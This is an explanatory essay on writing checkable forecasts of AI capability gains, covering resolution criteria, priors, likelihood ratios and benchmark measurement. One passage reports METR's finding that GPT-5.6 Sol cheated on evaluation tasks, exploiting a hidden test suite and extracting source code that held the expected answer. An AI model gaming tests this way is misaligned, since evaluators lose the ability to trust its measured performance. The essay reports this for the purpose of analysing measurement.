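# How much evidence a forecast of rapid AI capability gains requires

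## What these forecasts claim, and how to state one so that it can be checked

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do and when, with a probability or a range. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace the human researchers at an AI company will probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts behind such forecasts greatly overstate what AI achieves on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

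Lifland and his co-authors write for the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a forecast that goes further, from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He sees a "reasonable chance" that in six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine adds that most people in the same circle still think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

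We will eventually learn whether some of these forecasts were right, but only if they were stated precisely enough to check. Stating a forecast that precisely takes a little vocabulary and careful wording.

### What the common measures measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for marking them. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, so it cannot exceed 100%, and two models that both score 98% may differ in ways the test cannot show.

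METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by estimating how many hours it takes a skilled person. Its staff run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to the successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a job that takes a person ten hours, and it will fail at about half the jobs of that size. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours.

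The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, something like a general IQ. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. A point on the index has no meaning by itself, so people translate it into more concrete measures. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points would mean a horizon eight times as long, though the rule may well not hold for models outside that sample.

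### Modes, medians, conditions and odds

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 33% later or never. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she thinks the milestone has an even chance of having arrived, falls in 2029, because 2027 and 2028 together come to only 45%. She might also give a range of dates that she thinks has an 80% chance of including the arrival. These all describe the same opinion, so a newspaper could truthfully report either that she thinks 2027 is the most likely year or that she thinks the milestone will probably not arrive before 2029.

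Many AI forecasts are also conditional. The one from Lifland and colleagues, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such conditions can change the probability more than readers tend to notice. A forecaster might give the milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so with the same view of the technology, she considers the milestone likely if nobody slows down but slightly unlikely overall.

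Something like this may explain part of a disagreement in November 2026. Disagreeing with the AI Futures Project, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, but not far below. He attached a condition about slowdowns to his next sentence, about the end of 2028, but not to this one. So his disagreement with the forecasters could be about the technology or about what governments and companies will do.

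The remaining terms concern how evidence changes a probability. The prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before counting the evidence at hand. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule that joins them is short:

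new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior probability that a model will pass a certain hard programming test by June is 20%. In March a company publishes an encouraging result, of a kind that would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3. The prior odds are 0.25 (0.2/0.8), so the new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of about 43% (0.75/1.75). A colleague who started at 50% and read the result in the same way would end at 75%. The two agree about the evidence, but one ends below 50% and the other above it because their priors differed. Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's probability, however exciting it is.

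### Scores, work and society

People who say that AI is about to take off may mean that a score will rise, that AI will do some kind of real work, or that AI will change the economy or society. These claims need different evidence, and one can come true without the others. The writer Richard Hanania thinks that people who predicted very rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, and he finds this hard to reconcile with the absence of the expected economic growth and job losses. He faces this puzzle only because the claim about capability came true and the claim about economic or social change has not, at least so far.

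Even forecasters who expect the step from benchmark scores to real work to be short are uncertain about it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had been predicting its arrival from METR's time horizon, but they concede that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to it, or whether any finite horizon would. A forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon by some date is therefore not yet a forecast of an automated programmer, and people still dispute whether benchmark scores carry over to real work at all.

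Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, made the same distinction when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model's result on a puzzle benchmark impressive, denied that it proved artificial general intelligence, and predicted that the model would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. That prediction could be correct even if the score is real.

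Graders also confuse the levels. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that logs public predictions about AI, marks each as a hit or a miss, and prints the marking rule beside it. One of its misses belongs to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The site's rule counts the prediction as met if AI had displaced human radiologists by about 2021. AI had not displaced them, and the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That fairly refutes the advice about training, but it has little bearing on Hinton's first claim, that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021. Hinton made the two claims together, but judging how well he foresaw the technology requires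 comparing how accurately software and radiologists read scans.

Even within one level, a forecast can be ambiguous. Someone who gives a "timeline" of three years might be counting down to any of the things Zvi lists: an AI system with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AI running AI research with humans out of the loop, a visible takeover, or everyone's death.

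### Turning a loose claim into a checkable one

The written rule that settles a forecast goes by the name of resolution criteria. For claims about AI it has to cover seven things.

1. The measure: what someone will actually count, in what unit, and across which models, companies or tasks.
2. The threshold, including whether a best estimate above the line is enough or the whole margin of error has to clear it.
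3. The date. A company may have a model in December and announce it in February, so the rule should state whether the event or its publication has to fall before the deadline.
4. The source that decides. For much of what matters most here, the only organisation with the data is the one whose product is at issue.
5. A probability, as a number. Christiano's "reasonable chance" could be 5% or 40%, and no outcome would embarrass either reading.
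6. The conditions, in terms that a stranger could apply. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" leaves the forecaster to decide afterwards whether a two-month pause at one company was substantial. "No halt of three months or more in frontier training at two of the three leading companies" does not.
7. What happens if the measure breaks: another source, a named judge, or no result at all.

The last item matters more often than one might expect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions with some care, has historically had to annul about 8% of them. They also built a system that writes questions automatically, and had an expert resolve 100 of its questions by hand. Three had to be annulled, all because data were missing rather than because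 anyone disputed the wording. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one series, and for the other two the named source did not publish the figures.

Few current forecasts pass all seven tests, and the one at the head of this section does not. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This describes a capability level vividly and fairly clearly, but it is awkward to use as a measure because no company will face that choice in that form. Someone who wanted to bet on the forecast would need a stand-in, perhaps the share of research tasks at each level of automation, which Anthropic has begun to publish for its own staff. They would have to accept that the stand-in might produce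 a different result from the definition.

The same post gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is an honest display of uncertainty, or of disagreement among the authors, but a scorer can do nothing with it until each forecaster picks a number. (35% and 65% lie on opposite sides of even.)

### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was asked about jobs in an interview in Washington on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He estimated that the world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was "three to six months" away, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". He said people would still have to specify what the program was for and make the overall design decisions.

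Amodei's claim about code is unusually precise for public talk about AI. It gives a threshold and a deadline, 10 September 2025 at the latest, but no measure, source or probability. He did say "70 or 80 percent" earlier in the interview, but he was talking about the chance of AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years, so that number doesn't apply to the claim about code.

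In the same month, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", with much the same Nobel-level description, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn that statement into something testable. That work is much needed, because the statement and the interview differ. The interview's range of two to four years from March 2025 runs from early 2027 to early 2029, so Anthropic and its chief executive gave different dates for nearly the same milestone within a month, one with a probability and one with the word "expect".

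To judge whether Amodei's forecast about code was right, one has to know whose code he meant. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own code, but the topic was the future of employment, which suggests code in general. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took what it considered the charitable reading, Anthropic's own code, and still concluded that the forecast had probably not come true.

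There are many later figures, but their quality varies. Fortune (2026) obtained a company-wide range from an Anthropic spokesperson in January 2026, along with numbers for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and for Boris Cherny, an engineer there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure for May 2026. The best figure available here for Google dates from late 2024 and comes secondhand from the trade site AI Productivity.

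| Whose code | Share written by AI | Reported by | 90% by 10 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions on GitHub, US | about 29% (study of January 2026) | Fortune | No |
| Microsoft | about 30% (April 2025) | Fortune | Very unlikely |
| Google | about 25% (late 2024) | AI Productivity | Very unlikely: the share would have had to more than triple in under a year |
| Anthropic, whole company | 70–90% (January 2026) | Fortune | Probably not |
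| Anthropic, merged code | over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Claude Code team | about 90% (January 2026) | Fortune | Possibly |
| Boris Cherny's own code | 100% (January 2026) | Fortune | Possibly, for one engineer |

None of these figures dates from the deadline. That is what happens when nobody has agreed in advance who will do the counting.

The word "writing" is also ambiguous, because a model may generate a line that a programmer deletes a minute later. About six months after the interview, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast and received a failing grade for it, along with estimates that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's digest of industry surveys is weak evidence, but by these estimates a forecast of "40%" would have been right for generated code and badly wrong for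 production code. A looser definition raises the share. According to AI Productivity, Redwood's investigation put Anthropic's share closer to 90% than to 50% if any AI involvement counts.

AI's share of code can also be high when people write as much by hand as before. If a team still writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code. John Gruber made a version of this point in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), arguing that AI is producing apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the total. An engineer's hand-written output could therefore be anything up to 1.6 times (a fifth of eight) what it was in 2024. It is very likely far lower, because the engineers now mostly direct and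 review, but the share doesn't show that. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes Anthropic's concession that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

The last choice is whether to judge the forecast by its date or its direction. It missed its date for code in general, and most likely for Anthropic too; AI Forecast Ledger lists it as missed. Gruber had marked his calendar a year ahead, expecting to laugh at the forecast, but on 13 March 2026 he thought AI might well have written 90% of that day's lines of code. He offered no count. On direction it did better. At Anthropic, AI's share of code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, so anyone who heard the forecast and expected a large, quick shift there would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed it.

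Both verdicts deserve keeping. They answer different questions, though, and a forecaster shouldn't get to choose between them after the deadline. A version of the claim that left less room for choosing would have run roughly like this:

> There is a 60% probability that, by 10 September 2025, at least 90% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase in the previous 30 days will be ones that an AI model generated and no person rewrote. Anthropic's published count settles the question if the company explains its method. If no such count appears by 31 December 2025, an outside engineer named by both sides will estimate the share from a sample. If Anthropic refuses access, the question is void.

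The 60% is a placeholder, since only Amodei could have supplied the real number. He could also have forecast the trend by giving a median and a range for the share on that date, such as 65% with an 80% range from 35% to 92%. A result of 70% would then have counted as a miss on the headline claim and a good forecast of the trend, and nobody would have had to argue about which he had meant.

### When the measuring rule decides the result

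With a careful evaluator and a well-known test, one might expect these troubles to go away. Two results from 2026 suggest otherwise.

In June METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. Marking cheating attempts as failures, its standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the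 most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Someone might have forecast at New Year that some model would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of June. Judged by Sol's results, that forecast would be false under the first rule and true under the other two. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from the choice of how to mark cheats, and it equals about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

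A criterion that specified "METR's standard method" would have produced a definite but unreliable answer of no. The 24-hour threshold is well inside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The criterion therefore also needed to specify whether an estimate counts when the evaluator does not consider it robust. It seems best to leave the question open in that case until a sounder estimate is available, as long as everyone has agreed to that beforehand.

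The second case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps from one turn to the next. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing them. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

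In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and summarised old context. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument, although OpenAI had an interest in the higher score. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost.

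ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and both are useful. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions, and the adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. A forecast about the relative strength of models should specify the Standard harness, and a forecast about what customers will be able to get done should specify the adapter. A prediction that didn't name the harness, and said only that some model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026, would have come out true on one harness and, going by Astra's score, false on the other.

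A forecast should not mix scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including The Next Web in its own launch coverage, spread a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That eightfold rise within a few months is still impressive, but anyone who used the mixed comparison to resolve a forecasting question would have resolved it incorrectly.

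### A scenario's year is not a median

*AI 2027* tells a dated story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows. 2027 was roughly its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, although people have treated it as the date they predicted. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He says that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but that basically the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

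The medians at publication were later than the mode of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the original medians for artificial general intelligence as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers reported the change by comparing the old mode with the new medians. This made Lifland's forecast appear to move about eight years, from 2027 to 2035, when his median had moved by three or four. The group calls such comparisons wrong, but also admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

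Other forecasters would also find a gap between the mode and the median, because delays have a long tail. A research step that usually takes six months can easily take two years, but it can't finish more than six months early. Suppose a story needs four steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. A writer who picks the more likely outcome at every step gets a story that ends in two years. But the chance that all four steps go that fast is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, and the median time to the end is four years.

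Adding detail to a forecast also makes it less likely to be true, though more useful for thinking through what might happen, as Lifland says in the AXRP interview. If a forecast has ten independent details that each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

If a scenario fails to come true on schedule, that is weak evidence against its authors, who expected it to be wrong in most respects. A grader can fairly test only the probabilities they gave at the time, or the story's dated statements taken one by one, as a check on pace. Success should be graded the same way. If AI does take over AI research in 2027, the authors will deserve credit for whatever probability they had put on that year in April 2025, but not for putting the year in the title.

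In November 2026, Lifland wrote in a post that Zvi reproduces that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, the scenario's year. If 2027 ends without such a system and without a substantial slowdown, he will have been wrong about something he called likely.

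## Choosing a starting probability: who has to prove what

Two people can agree on a forecast's resolution criteria and on how to interpret each new result, yet still assign it very different probabilities because they started from different priors. In debates about AI, this usually becomes an argument about the burden of proof. People who doubt that AI will improve rapidly call the forecast extraordinary and ask for extraordinary evidence. Those who expect rapid improvement reply that it has been happening for years, so the extraordinary outcome would be for that to stop.

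### The maxim in odds

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the sentence "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. David Hume wrote in 1748 that nobody should believe testimony of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Pierre-Simon Laplace, one of the founders of probability theory, later used the example of an urn to express the idea in numbers.

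An urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports that it is white. The prior odds of white are 1 to 999. The witness is nine times as likely to report white when the ball is white as when it is black, so the report raises the odds to 9 to 999, a probability still below 1%.

If the urn instead holds a thousand numbered tickets and the same witness reports number 79, the report is 90% likely to be true, even though that ticket was exactly as improbable as the white ball. A mistaken witness has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and will rarely pick 79 by accident, so the likelihood ratio is about 9,000 instead of 9. A low prior makes a report hard to believe only if people would often make the same report even if it were false.

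Extraordinary evidence, then, is evidence with a high likelihood ratio, and it need not be dramatic. How high the ratio has to be depends on where one starts:

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 5% | 19 | 171 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 |

To reach the same probability, someone who starts at 5% needs a likelihood ratio about eight times as high as someone who starts at 30%. Their dispute is mostly about the prior, so more arguing over the latest benchmark won't settle it.

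Evidence can overcome a low prior because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply. Three such results with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises a probability of 5% to 59%. Three newspaper articles about the same press release count as only one piece of evidence, because they aren't independent.

### Claims that sound too wild

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky took the sceptic's reaction seriously and looked for the numbers behind it. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and he discloses that it produced four of the reports he relies on. He was defending forecasts about AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave such AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

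Karnofsky suggests that when a claim seems too wild but one can't find the flaw in the argument for it, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable. For example, a founder may have a good argument that her startup will be the next Google, but almost none of the huge number of startups do become Google. That gives a prior, and one can then ask what sets this startup apart. Karnofsky tries several such ways of looking at AI.

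Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another, because advanced AI might lead to a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. The lowest prior for this claim comes from treating this century as one picked at random from all past and future centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance of picking the most important century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

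He answers that this is not a century picked at random. For most of the past there were very few people and little compounding technical progress, and if humans ever spread through the galaxy, they will plausibly start within the next 100,000 years. These considerations bring the prior to about 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still roughly a hundred times too low for his conclusion. The remaining evidence must multiply the odds by a factor of about 180 to 430. He looks for that evidence in arguments about AI itself and in other unusual features of the present, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

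This prior is about how important the century is, and has much less to do with what AI will be able to do. Someone could accept the whole count and still forecast that AI will automate research by 2060, if they think even bigger changes will follow in later centuries.

Karnofsky's next prior fits a capability forecast better. Imagine someone who knows only how long people have tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much effort they have put in, and that they have not succeeded yet. An Open Philanthropy report on what it calls semi-informative priors works out what such a person should expect. It adapts an old puzzle about the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's answer to the puzzle leads to a simple rule. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

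*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

People often date the field of AI from 1956, which makes 65 years of failure by 2021. The rule then gives a 15/81 chance, about 19%, of success by 2036. After 5,000 years of failure, it would have given 0.3% over the same 15 years. A few decades without success are therefore weak evidence that the next few will also pass without it.

The bare rule is too generous, since it also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying. The report's more careful version gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 (with a range from 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky says these figures are not much lower than his own and concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. He is right for 2036, but he understates the burden a little for the later dates, because moving from 13% to 50% takes a ratio of 6.7 and moving from 20% to two-thirds takes a ratio of 8. That is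 a fair amount of evidence, although far less than the count of centuries required.

Karnofsky then considers an objection based on economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two hundred years, whereas the AI he describes might push growth to 100% a year or more, and recent figures showed no sign of such a change. He calls this objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. For later dates, he points to a longer history, in which growth mostly accelerated. One model of that history projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't rely on it heavily, and he is right not to, because it doesn't fit even the Industrial Revolution well.

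Karnofsky sees one past period when expectations for human-level AI were probably too high, and he thinks that is too little to justify a massive burden of proof on forecasts of it. The objection that excited technologists have always claimed it was just around the corner is an exaggeration, according to the history he cites. Hype about human-level AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was more about narrow commercial programs.

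His general complaint is that most of these objections would work equally well against a true claim. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and there must be something wrong with a habit of thought that reliably leads them to deny it.

The essay is often useful in arguments about AI, but it defends forecasts over decades and gives much less support to a forecast for next year. Seventy years after 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of success in the next twelve months, and that rule was already too generous. From there, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 71 just to reach even odds. Lifland and colleagues may have such evidence for 2027, but it has to come from what AI systems and companies are doing now, not from a general openness to wild futures.

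### The demand for better evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) argues the opposite. In this post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate which causes do the most good for the money, a researcher from Finland argues that forecasts of imminent AGI have almost no evidence behind them and cannot justify the funding or drastic policies based on them.

Much depends on what counts as evidence. The author uses the word as evidence-based policy-making does, for careful studies that have stood up to criticism and, ideally, been replicated. Intuitions and anecdotes don't qualify. A commenter objected that published science is messier than this suggests, as failed replications show, and that METR's measurements and benchmark results are evidence, even if not strong evidence. The author conceded that peer review is no guarantee, that unreviewed papers can be sound,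 and that METR's conclusions might be correct despite flaws in its method. But the author insisted on some minimum standard, because otherwise a creationist could present the existence of life as "limited evidence" for a designer and ask for action on it.

Likelihood ratios can account for weak evidence without setting a minimum standard that evidence must meet. For example, the existence of complex life barely favors creationism over evolution, because we would expect to see complex life under either explanation. A rough, unreplicated study of AI should be judged the same way, by asking how often a study like this would have found the same thing if the claim were false. If the answer is "quite often", the ratio might be 1.5 instead of 10. It would be a mistake to round that small update down to nothing, especially if there are several such studies and they don't share the same flaw.

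The post's argument about stories is stronger. *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both tell stories, and the author points out that somebody can always write another with a different ending. In one of the book's parables, a king threatens to kill alchemists unless they turn lead into gold. The author took the gold to be godlike AI, an impossible goal, and the king's threat to be bankruptcy for OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to be AI that shares human aims and the king to be AI that kills everyone. Because the parable works for both sides, its likelihood ratio is about 1.

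The author is almost as skeptical of purpose-built forecasting models, comparing them to the spreadsheets that politicians bring to a debate over a new railway, in which each side adjusts the number of future passengers until the project looks wonderful or hopeless. The author thinks laypeople should distrust any such model unless academic consensus supports it. One commenter pointed out that the post's case against the model behind *AI 2027* consisted of links to two blog posts, which are not an academic consensus either. The author replied that academics had hardly discussed the model.

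Both have a point. If few academics work on a question, their silence is weak evidence for or against any one answer. But when a model's result depends mainly on numbers its makers chose by intuition, the model is chiefly a record of what they believe, and it deserves little more weight than their opinion would without the equations.

The post also objects that people measure one thing and draw conclusions about another. METR's tasks cover a limited domain, many of them look unlike real programming work, and companies can train models to do well on tests. These points are fair, but the claim that fast progress in programming is "in no way evidence" of progress elsewhere is too strong. Programming scores are surely somewhat more likely to rise quickly if AI is getting better in general than if it isn't, though people can reasonably disagree about how much more likely.

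Finally, the author calls existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and would rather spend money on causes with proven benefits. In a rather heated thread, the commenters shifted from discussing what to believe to discussing what to do. One argued that keeping the status quo is also a decision with consequences, and that people should compare their best estimates for every option without giving any option a special burden of proof. The author replied that the real choice was between acting on AI without evidence and acting on something else with evidence. Another commenter added that people who pick the best-looking option from a list of uncertain estimates tend to pick one they have overestimated, so they should discount the uncertain ones heavily. The first commenter agreed with discounting but held that an uncertain option can still be the best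 choice afterward.

The consequences of being wrong should affect what we do about a forecast, but not the prior we assign to it. A disaster isn't more probable because it would be terrible, or less probable because acting on the forecast would be expensive.

Another reply to the demand for evidence is that a confident "not soon" is also a forecast. Someone who gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving within ten years needs reasons for that number. Saying that nobody can know how long it will take doesn't justify it, because real ignorance about timing spreads the probability over near dates as well as distant ones. One possible reason is that today's systems can't keep learning on the job and no one knows how to fix that. Its strength depends on how sure we should be that this is true and that nobody will fix it within ten years.

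### What "nothing unusual happens" predicts

Most people who choose a prior, or starting probability, ask what would happen if nothing unusual occurred. They then compare the claim with a set of past cases, known as a reference class, and base a default forecast on it. But the same history can support several default forecasts.

Take METR's 80% time horizon, which Naam put at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. For the sake of the example, assume that it has been doubling every four months, so that a year earlier it was half an hour. Here are three ways for nothing unusual to happen next:

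| Default forecast | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in level | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Same yearly gain in hours (3.5) | 7.5 hours | 11 hours |
| No change in growth rate | 32 hours | 256 hours |

After two years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 64. In the top row, AI reliably handles half a day's work, while in the bottom row it handles more than six working weeks. A prediction of 200 hours is therefore wild if you start from the top row but slightly cautious if you start from the bottom one.

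In much of ordinary life, the choice of default hardly matters. If an economy is at 100 and growing by 3% a year, it will be at 100 next year if its level stays the same and at 103 if its growth rate does. Experience with slow changes like this therefore doesn't prepare people for how much the choice matters when something doubles every few months. The length of the forecast matters too. After one month, the time horizon in the example would be 4 hours if its level stayed the same and about 4.8 hours if its growth rate did.

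Assuming no change in level and assuming a constant growth rate can both lead to large errors. In February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. A forecast of no change would have been far too low for May 2026, when the share was over 80%. But if the share started at 3%, another fifteen months of growth at the same rate would bring it to more than 2,000%, which is impossible. A time horizon has no such ceiling, but the money, chips and electricity behind it can't multiply forever. A constant growth rate is a good default only while there is some reason to expect the causes of the growth to continue.

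### Past technologies, failed predictions and surveys

Past technologies can help show whether such growth is unusual, but a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the examples. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. Researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still have no commercial power station. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, about a century before anyone built a working electronic one. Famous inventions are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that succeeded. A useful reference class would include every technology that looked as promising as AI does now and had similar funding, whether or not it succeeded.

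The record of failed AI predictions has a different defect. Until a milestone arrives, every expired prediction of it has failed, so we would see a long list of failures whether AGI is one year away or a hundred. The list does show that a researcher's confidence is weak evidence. A record of dated predictions about smaller things, such as test scores or the share of code that AI writes, is a better basis for a prior about the technology, because those predictions can come true on time, come true early or fail.

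Experts answering a survey also have to choose a reference class, and their answers can change a great deal with the wording of the question. It is also unclear who the experts are. Karnofsky thought that no field was devoted to forecasting transformative AI, and that expert opinion therefore neither supported nor contradicted his claims. Someone who knows a lot about training language models may never have thought hard about the pace of progress across the industry. A survey median is still a reasonable default for people with no view of their own, partly because they didn't pick it to win an argument.

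### Combining defaults

Since none of these defaults is clearly right, a forecaster should use several and weight them. Suppose the question is whether the 80% horizon in the example will reach 24 hours within a year. If progress stops, the chance is perhaps 2%, to allow for errors of measurement. If the growth rate holds, the central estimate is 32 hours and the chance might be 70%. If growth slows to a doubling every eight months, the central estimate is about 11 hours and the chance might be 10%. A forecaster who gives these possibilities weights of 10%, 50% and 40% gets

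0.10 × 2% + 0.50 × 70% + 0.40 × 10% = 39%

A more sceptical colleague, who gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, gets 26%. The two still disagree, but a single piece of evidence with a ratio of about 2 would move the sceptic past the other's starting point. If each had picked one convenient default, they would have started at 2% and 70%, and closing the gap would have taken a ratio of over 100.

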